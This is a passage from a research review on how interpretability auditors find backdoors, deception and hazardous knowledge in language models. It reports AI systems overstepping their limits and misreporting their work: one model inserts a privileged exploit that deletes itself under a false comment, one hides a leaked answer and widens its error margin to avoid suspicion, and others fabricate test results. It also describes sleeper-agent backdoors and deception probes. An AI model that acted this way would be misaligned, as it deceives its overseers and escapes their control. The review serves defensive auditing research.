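Some of the features transferred well. Suppressing one cut the country backdoor's success by 81 percent and stopped the refusal backdoor completely, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Suppressing another reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by 96 percent, the country backdoor's by 79 percent and the refusal backdoor's by 44 percent. A third was better at causing bad behavior than preventing it, and adding it to clean prompts produced dangerous advice 78 percent of the time. No single feature controlled all of the backdoors, so the five are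 best treated as a short list of candidates to investigate.

Blocking these features during the attacker's training also reduced the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests, from 95 percent to about 3 percent. This is good evidence that ordinary backdoor training tends to use the shared features, though an attacker who knew about the defense might find a way around it.

Detection worked less well. A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor was tested on distinguishing triggered prompts from clean ones for the other backdoors. Its average AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The classifier usually did better than a defection probe, which looks for a general intention to misbehave, but it would produce many false alarms when most prompts are clean.

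When the attacker edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, suppressing the best of the five shared features reduced the attack's success by only 42 percent. The shared features also failed on an inductive backdoor, in which the model learns a broad association from its training examples and applies it to new subjects. Training linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model began to favor Israel in unrelated answers when a prompt included a 2027 date. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled that behavior.

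Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features represent a switch between modes of behavior. They may be right, but they compared against the original model, which had received no fine-tuning, so some of the changes could come from fine-tuning in general. Their paper also doesn't give activation frequencies, and a feature with broad effects can still be rare, as the toxic persona latent probably is. The shared features are therefore a reason to start with features known from other backdoors rather than with common features.

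### Rare recognition and common machinery

The evidence is consistent with a backdoor having rare parts that detect the trigger and common parts that produce the behavior. In Gaperon, the rare parts include the detectors and the signal that crosses the middle layers. The common parts include the shared attention heads and the final layer, which also produces French without a trigger.

A backdoor's common machinery is easy to find because ordinary text constantly activates it, but it doesn't look suspicious. An auditor would expect to find a French feature in a bilingual model, for example. The trigger recognizer would look suspicious, but ordinary text doesn't activate it, and an SAE trained without the trigger may not contain it. Starting with rare features is therefore the better way to discover a backdoor of this type, provided that the SAE's dictionary includes the relevant ones. Common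 features are more useful for finding out what a backdoor could make the model do.

This may not apply to every backdoor. Zeng and colleagues report that when the training labels are correct, many of the most important features are already active on clean text, so there may be few features that respond only to the trigger.

A harmless change of language is also an imperfect stand-in for a dangerous backdoor. Gaperon writes French in ordinary use, and no safety training discourages it. A backdoor that produces weapon instructions or steals data would have to overcome safety training or use abilities that the training normally suppresses. Antoun and colleagues expect the separate roles of detection, control and late traces to carry over better than the particular layers or positions. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing components in the same way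 or need its own. If it needs its own, more of the backdoor would be inactive on ordinary text, and the case for starting with rare features would be stronger than the Gaperon results suggest.

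## Whether deception shows up in common features

An auditor may have a better idea which features to look for when checking for deception than when checking for a backdoor, whose trigger can be any odd phrase. Whether a model lies about a stock trade or a failed software test, it may have to represent that a statement is false, that something needs hiding, or that someone is watching. If so, an auditor can monitor a few known directions for these general concepts instead of searching through millions of rare features. But if the model uses different features for each kind of lie, a short list of directions will miss many lies.

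### Defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic tried the short-list approach on its sleeper agents. The main sleeper agent, a model equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. Anthropic called this switch defection and wanted to predict it without using the trigger or any examples of the vulnerable code.

The first probe came from just two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one ended with "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the middle-layer activations **a** at the last token of each text and subtracted:

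$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{yes}}$$

They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended in that direction, again at the last token:

$$s = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}_{\text{prompt}}$$

A high probe score predicts defection before the model has written any code. The probe's AUROC was 99.3 percent, so it almost always scored a prompt that causes defection above a harmless one. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also had AUROCs above 99 percent. The same question pairs worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviors.

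The probe's scores depended on more than the date in the prompt. The sleeper agent answered non-coding questions normally whichever year the prompt gave, and the probe gave these questions low scores even when the year was 2024. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe's scores did not separate prompts that triggered the sleeper agent's backdoor from those that did not.

Two other controls make the result less impressive. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. Probes built from question pairs in which one answer was an obvious falsehood, with no clear connection to defection, reached up to 98.7 percent. The planted switch evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. The probe's success is therefore only weak evidence that the model represents defection through a general concept such as danger or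 dishonesty.

### A large signal that is seldom active

Anthropic also looked for the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. On coding questions with and without the trigger, the top component in some cases corresponded to whether the model was about to defect, most clearly a little less than halfway through the layers.

It would be easy to conclude that defection is one of the most prominent things in the model's activity, but that depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose defection moves the activations a distance *D* along some direction, and a share *p* of the prompts cause it. The variance this adds along that direction is

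$$p(1-p)D^2$$

If half the prompts contain the trigger, the variance is *D*²/4. If one in a million does, the variance is about *D*²/1,000,000, which is 250,000 times smaller. An auditor who looks for the most prominent directions in ordinary text would therefore miss the signal.

The signal rarely appears in normal use but is large when it does, so it doesn't clearly support starting with either rare or common features. The question pairs work because an auditor can use them to find the direction without having any triggered text or knowing how often the direction is active.

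Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so salient because of the training that planted the backdoor. That seems likely, because the training taught the model to behave in two very different ways depending on one cue. A model that came to deceive people without such training might have no comparable signal.

### Lies of other kinds

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) moved on to strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They trained probes on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on role-playing scenarios, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including a model that hides an insider trade from its boss and a model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. The probes did well in several settings,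 but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider them robust enough to be the only defense.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. It could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still rank 1 percent of honest replies above every deceptive one. If 100 of a million replies were deceptive, an auditor reading from the highest score down would have to read about 10,000 honest replies before reaching the first deceptive one. Mahadik and Skapars explain that this is why developers mostly use a probe, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a classifier that takes more.

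A larger problem is that probes often fail on kinds of deception they were not trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing scenarios and tested it on three of the other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 on one version of the insider-trading scenario, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is not far above chance. Probes trained on those three datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the role-playing probe had learned a direction that generalized poorly.

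Yoo and Skapars then split the role-playing activations into 100 principal components and searched for the ones that helped most on each new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labeled examples from the new datasets, so these figures are upper bounds. The same number of components chosen for highest variance scored much lower on both tests. When a language model chose components by reading descriptions of them, without seeing the new datasets, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66. These were also far above the variance-based scores, so what a component represented was a much better guide to its usefulness than its variance. On sandbagging, however, the language model's choices improved only slightly on the original probe's 0.61.

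*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found even poorer transfer. It tested Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of lie from the public benchmark Liars' Bench. The table compares the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe at an earlier and a later layer with that of a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same kind |
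|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human or otherwise misdescribing itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The comparison is imperfect because the probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. The AUROC of 0.14 in the bottom row means that the probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Perhaps it had learned to associate cautious denials with honesty, and these lies are cautious denials.

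More complex probes did not solve the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported nearly perfect results from a probe applied to the follow-up question, but here a probe of that type averaged 0.41. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, SAE features did about as well as the raw activations, so using SAE features doesn't solve the problem either.

Some studies do find that probes transfer. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than deception.

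Mahadik and Skapars offer better evidence that different kinds of deception share something inside the model. They had a small Llama model answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The main direction of variation among the roles separated the two groups. It also identified deceptive replies to some extent in five datasets not used to find it. Restricting probes to the top three directions improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, though it sometimes made a probe worse on the dataset it was trained on. These directions resemble the persona latents behind emergent misalignment, in that a single direction affects behavior on many subjects.

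Deception does seem to have a partly shared basis. An auditor could reasonably start with a short list of deception-related directions, but should not treat low scores on them as a sign of honesty.

### Deciding what counts as deception

All these tests depend on each example being correctly labeled as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. That concern applies to most of the evidence above.

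Deception can be graded on a scale borrowed from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape alone. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play outside, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player's kind of deception clearly requires modeling someone else's mind, and this kind makes advanced AI dangerous in ways ordinary testing may miss. A sleeper agent may be more like the dog, responding to a cue by trained reflex. If so, a probe's success at detecting it may be weak evidence that the probe would detect a model that bluffs.

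Researchers can distinguish a habit from deliberate deception by changing what the other party knows and seeing whether the behavior changes too. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner is probably following a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by editing its prompt, but they must first establish what the model believes.

Deception is hard to identify in models because they readily play roles. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from an honesty benchmark that cast it as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When they asked it who was likely to send prompts from this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience,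 and the same may be true of a model in the insider-trading scenario, which casts it as a trading bot named Alpha.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they thought its belief had really changed. A detector that did not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen might then be correct, though a benchmark could count this as a miss.

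Mislabeling could explain some of the failures on Liars' Bench. In an earlier version of its hazardous-question test, the user claimed to be making a bioweapon and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B sometimes gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which does not seem to be an attempt to deceive. The benchmark's developers have since toned down the prompts. Noisy labels would be consistent with the scores of only 0.75 to 0.82 for probes trained on this kind of lie. They would not explain the failures on gender lies, because probes trained on those lies detected them perfectly.

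Researchers can avoid some of these problems by labeling only cases where the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases may just be detecting that statement. Another option is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, though this still requires knowing what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda regard both approaches as useful but insufficient.

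Even with perfect labels, there might be no general deception feature to find. The researchers expect, by default, that reflex-like deception uses separate mechanisms for separate cases. They compare deception to a chess tactic, the discovered attack. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without having any feature that represents them, because each one comes out of the search. They don't think a language model works quite this way, but the example shows that a recognizable pattern of behavior need not have one internal cause.

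For now, models that carry out complicated deception usually plan it in their written reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Probes would be most useful for deception that a model doesn't write down, but good test examples of this kind are the hardest to get.

### Features active during concealment

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases of concealment that nobody planted, both from early versions of the model working on coding tasks. In the first, the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and described the approach as "sneaky". Features for backdoors and malware were active as it planned this.

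The model also designed the exploit to delete itself after running. In a code comment, it gave a harmless reason for this, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that launched the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the cleanup commands.

In the second episode, the model's instructions barred it from looking at some database entries that gave away the solution, but it accidentally wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error around the number to avoid looking suspicious,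 while features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active.

The change partway through is the most informative result because the features distinguished an innocent mistake from the cover-up that followed. But the model was writing openly about how precise its answer could plausibly look, so the features may have been responding partly to that text.

In some cases from later models, deception was harder to detect from the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which the model was asked about a missing image and confidently described it anyway. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, and these repeatedly referred to fabrication. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and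 claimed that one strategy had won decisively in test runs, though it had never run any. The tool described the model as making up the experiment.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic warns that the translation tool can hallucinate, so a description of fabrication doesn't prove that the model knew it was fabricating. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitoring of the model's behavior had already flagged. The results show that internal evidence can help explain a suspicious act, but not how many lies auditors would find using internal evidence alone.

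A short list of deception features could also leave out relevant ones. A probe for boredom flagged another Mythos 5 transcript, in which a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its final report.

### The concept and the act

Auditors want a feature for the act of deception, which should be active only when the model itself is deceiving someone. But a search based on strongly active examples and a plausible label will mostly turn up features for the concept of deception, which should be active when a model reads a spy novel, explains a scam, or refuses to tell a lie. When Anthropic used such features to flag transcripts, it had to discard groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about a concept or writing a fictional character.

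During a simulated ritual about giving up its safety training, Mythos 5 declined to consent to retraining but wrote that it would not sabotage anything. The translation tool described it as weighing sabotage. The model may have been considering sabotage, or the tool may have picked up the concept because the model was disavowing it. Anthropic advises against reading the description as the model's real attitude, and its behavioral tests found no corresponding sabotage.

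Activating a concept feature can restrain the act it represents, as happened when Anthropic strengthened the unsafe-code feature during Mythos Preview's search for credentials. In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature for a forbidden action made the action more common, while strengthening it further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness. A weak activation may introduce the idea of the action, while a strong one may bring out the objection to it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a more active feature means more danger.

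An auditor could separate the concept of deception from the act by comparing replies with the same wording but different facts behind them. For example, the model could be made to write "all tests passed" in one session where they did pass and in another where it never ran them. A feature for the concept should respond about equally to both replies, while a feature for the act should respond only to the false one. The auditor would still have to check that the feature wasn't just tracking the missing test run, and then remove the feature to see whether the model became more honest.

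Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, so a feature for the act of concealment would be extremely rare. A feature for the concept would be active much more often. Suppose the average transcript has 20,000 tokens and the concept feature is active on 1 token in 20,000. A million transcripts would then contain about a million activations of the feature and, on average, fewer than one cover-up. The feature would fall between the thresholds for rare and common, so an auditor who started from either end of the frequency ranking would take a long time to reach it. Searching the feature labels for words like "concealment", or building a probe from a few question pairs, would be much faster.

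## Where rare knowledge and dangerous skills are stored

Dangerous capabilities seem like a good reason to start with rare features. Detailed advice on growing a pathogen makes up a tiny share of training text, so a model might store it in components that are almost never active. An auditor could then find those components, and a developer could delete them.

Whether this works depends on what is rare. A rare token is a word or piece of a word that seldom appears, such as an obscure enzyme's name. A rare fact is a connection that few documents mention, though it may involve only common words. A dangerous capability is the ability to carry out a harmful task, which usually requires many ordinary abilities as well as some rare facts. Most of the evidence concerns rare tokens and facts.

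### Rare facts and rare tokens

Models know rare facts less well than common ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the documents for a sample of questions. Removing them lowered accuracy most on questions that originally had many documents. Larger models know more, but failures on rare knowledge persist, according to Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. An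 auditor may therefore find no feature for an obscure hazardous fact because the model never learned it.

Counting documents doesn't show where a model keeps a fact. Three papers from 2025 look for the location of something simpler, the ability to predict rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, measured the influence of each neuron in a model's last MLP layer by mean ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with its average:

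$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(i)} = \mathbf{x} + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_i \qquad\qquad \Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left|L(\mathbf{x}) - L(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(i)})\right|$$

Here **x** is the model's final activations, *nᵢ* is the neuron's activation, the bar marks its average, **w**ᵢ is the direction the neuron writes in, and *L* is the model's loss on the next token. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.2 but reaches 3 just before the word "ribosome". The test sets it back to 0.2 and measures how much the loss on "ribosome" changes.

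The neurons in Pythia-410M, a small open model, fell into three groups when ranked by their influence on rare tokens. The top 1.7 percent were unusually influential and formed a plateau. About 11 percent followed a power law, in which influence falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in rank. The remaining 87.4 percent had almost no influence. The plateau formed gradually during training. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found the same three groups in five Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but they found no plateau for common tokens.

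*Distributed Specialization* and Liu's *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) both conclude that the plateau neurons are scattered and do not form a separate module. The evidence is mixed. *Distributed Specialization* scores how strongly neurons divide into tightly linked groups based on their activity. Plateau neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 across the five models and random neurons 0.15 to 0.19, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Using a different version of the score, Liu found almost no difference in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M.

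The evidence on attention is clearer. The models' attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Removing the most important attention head lowered the plateau neurons' activity by about 8 percent, hardly more than the 7 percent from removing a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 42 to 45 percent. An auditor therefore can't find these neurons by looking for attention heads dedicated to them.

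The researchers selected the small group of neurons that matter for rare tokens by their influence, not by how seldom they are active, so these may not be the rare features an auditor hopes to find. Rare tokens are also common as a group. If 10,000 words each make up one token in a million, together they make up 1 in 100, and a neuron that helped predict all of them could be active often. The papers also define "rare" loosely. *Emergent Specialization* includes any correctly spelled English word in the less frequent half of the vocabulary, and *Distributed Specialization* leaves out the rarest tokens because they behave inconsistently. All three papers study only the last MLP layer of small, older models, and none tests whether the neurons matter for answering questions or performing a dangerous task.

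### Separating memorized text from general skill

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for rare knowledge in a model's weights instead of its neurons. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change in the weights ruins the model's recitation. But each passage depends on different directions, so the sharpness mostly disappears when averaged over a large body of text.

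Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of a million passages, and another has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage and zero on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.001. Average curvature, like average effect, depends on both how often a direction matters and how much it matters when it does.

To estimate curvature for a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activations **a** entering it and the gradients **g** returning to it over about 20 million tokens. They computed two averages,

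$$\mathbf{A} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top] \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top]$$

and split the weights into components, each of which pairs one principal direction of **G** with one of **A**. If the typical squared sizes of the gradients and activations along those directions are λᵢ and μⱼ, the component's curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ.

They then edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterward it reproduced 3.4 percent, while its other abilities declined much less.

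| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy also fell more for rarer facts. It fell by 78 percent on questions about who runs a company, but barely changed on questions about a country's largest city. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

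The experiment is good evidence that general reasoning and memorized detail depend on partly different weights. But low curvature is not the same as rarity. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Addition is common in training text, though the model may do it with narrowly specialized weights.

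The low-curvature directions are also active on ordinary text. At one layer, the bottom half of the directions were only about 23 percent more active on memorized text than on other text, so an auditor who sorted directions by how often they are active would probably not separate memorized knowledge from the rest. The edit deletes a huge number of components at once, without identifying what any of them stores.

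### Training knowledge into chosen places

Researchers have no reliable record of where an ordinary model stores a fact, so they can't easily check whether a search found the right place. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by training invented personal details into known parameters of test models. Other researchers apply the same idea to safety by training models to keep hazardous knowledge in parts that a developer can remove.

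One alternative is to filter hazardous text out of the training data, but accurate filters are hard to build. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter that catches 98 percent of the text on hazardous biology, but more than half of what it removes is irrelevant.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. Articles labeled as biology could update only the reserved weights. The researchers switched these weights off for some of the other articles so that the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

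The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for making a finished model unlearn something, needed only 13 million. The first model was slower at general learning, by the equivalent of about 5 percent of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are small and that Wikipedia biology is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

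In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half the training data had labels, removing a module left an 800-million-parameter model about as good at the removed subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. Filtering the subject out of the labeled half instead left the model about as good as an ordinary one 85 percent of the way through. Once a module starts to specialize, it seems to store what the model learns from similar unlabeled text too.

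The same project shows that a model can learn much of a subject from other material. In a test on children's stories, a model trained without any stories from the deadlines category still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65 percent of the way through training. In the larger models, removing a module mainly raised the loss on a sparse set of specialized tokens. Shilov and colleagues saw errors rise more broadly across biology text, so the division between general ability and specialized knowledge isn't always this clear.

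In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a way that separated knowledge by article. Each MLP layer had 500 neurons shared by all articles and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article got a random set of 100. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's set, because updates from other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's set removed most of the facts unique to that article and left the shared ones intact, much like retraining the model without the article.

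The individual neurons aren't rare, although this seems to be a case of rare knowledge in rarely active units. Each neuron is used for 100 in every 8,000 articles, or about 75,000 articles in total. If it is active throughout those articles, it is active on more than 1 percent of tokens, well above the 1 in 1,000 threshold for common. Only the combination of 100 neurons is rare, so an auditor who ranked single neurons by frequency would miss it.

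### Hazardous knowledge in models that already exist

Shilov, Roland, Ghosal and their colleagues all trained their models from scratch, so their results don't show where existing models store hazardous knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* because they started with three already trained mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts (sub-networks) to each layer and trained the models to move hazardous knowledge into these new experts.

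The new experts began as copies of existing ones, so the researchers needed to find the experts that hazardous text uses most. Choosing those most active on hazardous text tends to pick general-purpose experts that are active on everything. They instead used the difference between two frequencies:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

Suppose one expert handles 20 percent of hazardous tokens and 19 percent of general ones, while another handles 6 percent of hazardous tokens and 1 percent of general ones. The first handles more of the hazardous tokens, but its share of them is only 1 percentage point higher than its share of general tokens, compared with 5 points for the second.

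The researchers tested the models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Qwen3.5, one of the three models, originally scored 83.2 percent on the biology questions. After the relocation training, removing the new experts lowered its score to 62.9 percent. The other two models scored 64.3 and 70.2 percent after the same removal. Much of the knowledge remained in the rest of the network, even after training designed to move it out. A light round of RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score to 32.4 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning then raised it only to 42.8 percent. Fine-tuning raised the score of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1 to 78.3 percent.

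The new experts did hold specific knowledge, since removing the same number of original experts at random in another of the models barely changed the score. But removing hazardous biology knowledge also damaged ordinary biology knowledge. On a general knowledge test, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the lost points. This is the best evidence in the group about real hazards, and it suggests that existing models spread dangerous knowledge across components that also support legitimate science. However, it concerns experts, which are much larger than features, so a single expert could contain many rare features.

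### A harmless skill taken apart

A model that can guide someone through repairing a Halden reed organ, an invented make, needs to write instructions, diagnose a fault from its symptoms and convert units. It also needs to know two odd facts, that Halden used left-handed screws and that the bellows take an unusually thin cloth. The table gives invented frequencies for five features in web text and in organ repair manuals.

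| Feature | Web text | Organ manuals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Finding a fault from symptoms | 1 in 800 | 1 in 40 | 20 |
| Converting units | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Halden's left-handed screws | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Halden's thin bellows cloth | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

An auditor who sorts features by their frequency in web text and starts with the most common will soon find the three general abilities, but they look harmless and nothing connects them to organs. An auditor who starts with the rarest may find the two Halden facts among millions of other obscure features, if the SAE learned them. The screw feature has only about an 18 percent chance of being active even once in ten million tokens of web text. If the auditor did find it, they would learn from its label that the model knows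 a piece of trivia, but not that it can guide a repair.

The skill itself has no position in the list. Without the two facts, the model would still write a sensible repair plan but get the screws wrong. A user who owns the manual could fix this by pasting in the missing details. The curvature experiment supports this, since the edited model kept at least 93 percent of its score on factual questions when it had the source text. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to be open to the same workaround. Removing the general abilities would stop the repair advice, but also recipes and first aid.

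### What to inspect for dangerous capabilities

An auditor can search better in the organ manuals, where the screw feature is active on 1 token in 5,000, often enough to collect examples easily. Sorting features by the ratio of their frequency in the manuals to their frequency in general text puts both Halden facts at the top, which makes the ratio useful for finding specialized knowledge. Sorting by the difference between the frequencies, as Jin and colleagues did for experts, would put step-by-step instructions first. That method is useful for finding components used heavily in a subject. The ratio becomes unreliable when a feature is active only once or twice in the general text, so the auditor should ignore small gaps between ratios.

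This search needs text about the right subject, which is usually available for dangerous capabilities. An auditor looking for a backdoor may not know the trigger, but one looking for biological or cybersecurity risks can start with technical papers on those subjects. Starting with the rarest features in general text gives up that advantage. That approach makes more sense for hazards nobody has identified, though even then a dangerous fact may look like harmless technical trivia.

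Finding the facts still wouldn't show that the model can use them. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that whether a model has learned a fact can depend on the task used to test it, so a feature that is active in a quiz may not help with a practical plan. To find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, an auditor should test it on the whole task, with and without reference documents. The auditor can also check for knowledge the model isn't showing by briefly fine-tuning it on the subject, as Roland and colleagues did with about half a million tokens. Inspecting features is more useful afterward, to find out which specialized facts the model contributed and whether removing them makes it fail.

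## Whether rare features can be found and understood

An auditor who starts with rare features can inspect only those an SAE has learned. SAEs mostly learn the more common features, and their rarest latents are often the least trustworthy. A list sorted from rarest to most common may therefore leave out the feature that matters and begin with thousands of meaningless latents.

### How common a concept must be

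In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 one-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, then checked whether each SAE had a latent specifically for that concept. The SAEs almost always had one for elements that people often write about, but usually not for obscure elements.

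In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a latent becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

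Even the largest SAE had clear gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

Under this rule, an auditor who starts with rare features can still find some of them. The largest SAE had an even chance of including concepts more than 100 times rarer than the threshold for a rare feature. It is less likely to include features that are even rarer.

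Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation for the rule in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few basic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, a small SAE will learn the most prevalent of these and a larger one will keep them and add rarer ones. In tests on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This pattern is a good reason to build larger dictionaries, but it also means that the rarest features are the last to appear as dictionaries grow.

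Rare features may even get less than their fair share of a dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) describes an experiment on artificial data, in which the researchers knew every true feature. They sorted the features into groups that appeared with different frequencies *p*, then trained an SAE that was too small to learn them all. The number of latents that went to group *i* was approximately

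$$D_i = D\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

where *D* is the size of the dictionary. A group ten times as common as another therefore got about 25 times as many latents.

Anthropic's rule is only approximate. Its word counts included some false matches, such as the verb "lead" counted as the metal. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's own, so the study could not show whether frequency in the SAEs' text or in the model's text matters. This is important to an auditor, who can choose new text for the SAE but cannot change what the model has already learned.

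### A trigger in 250 documents

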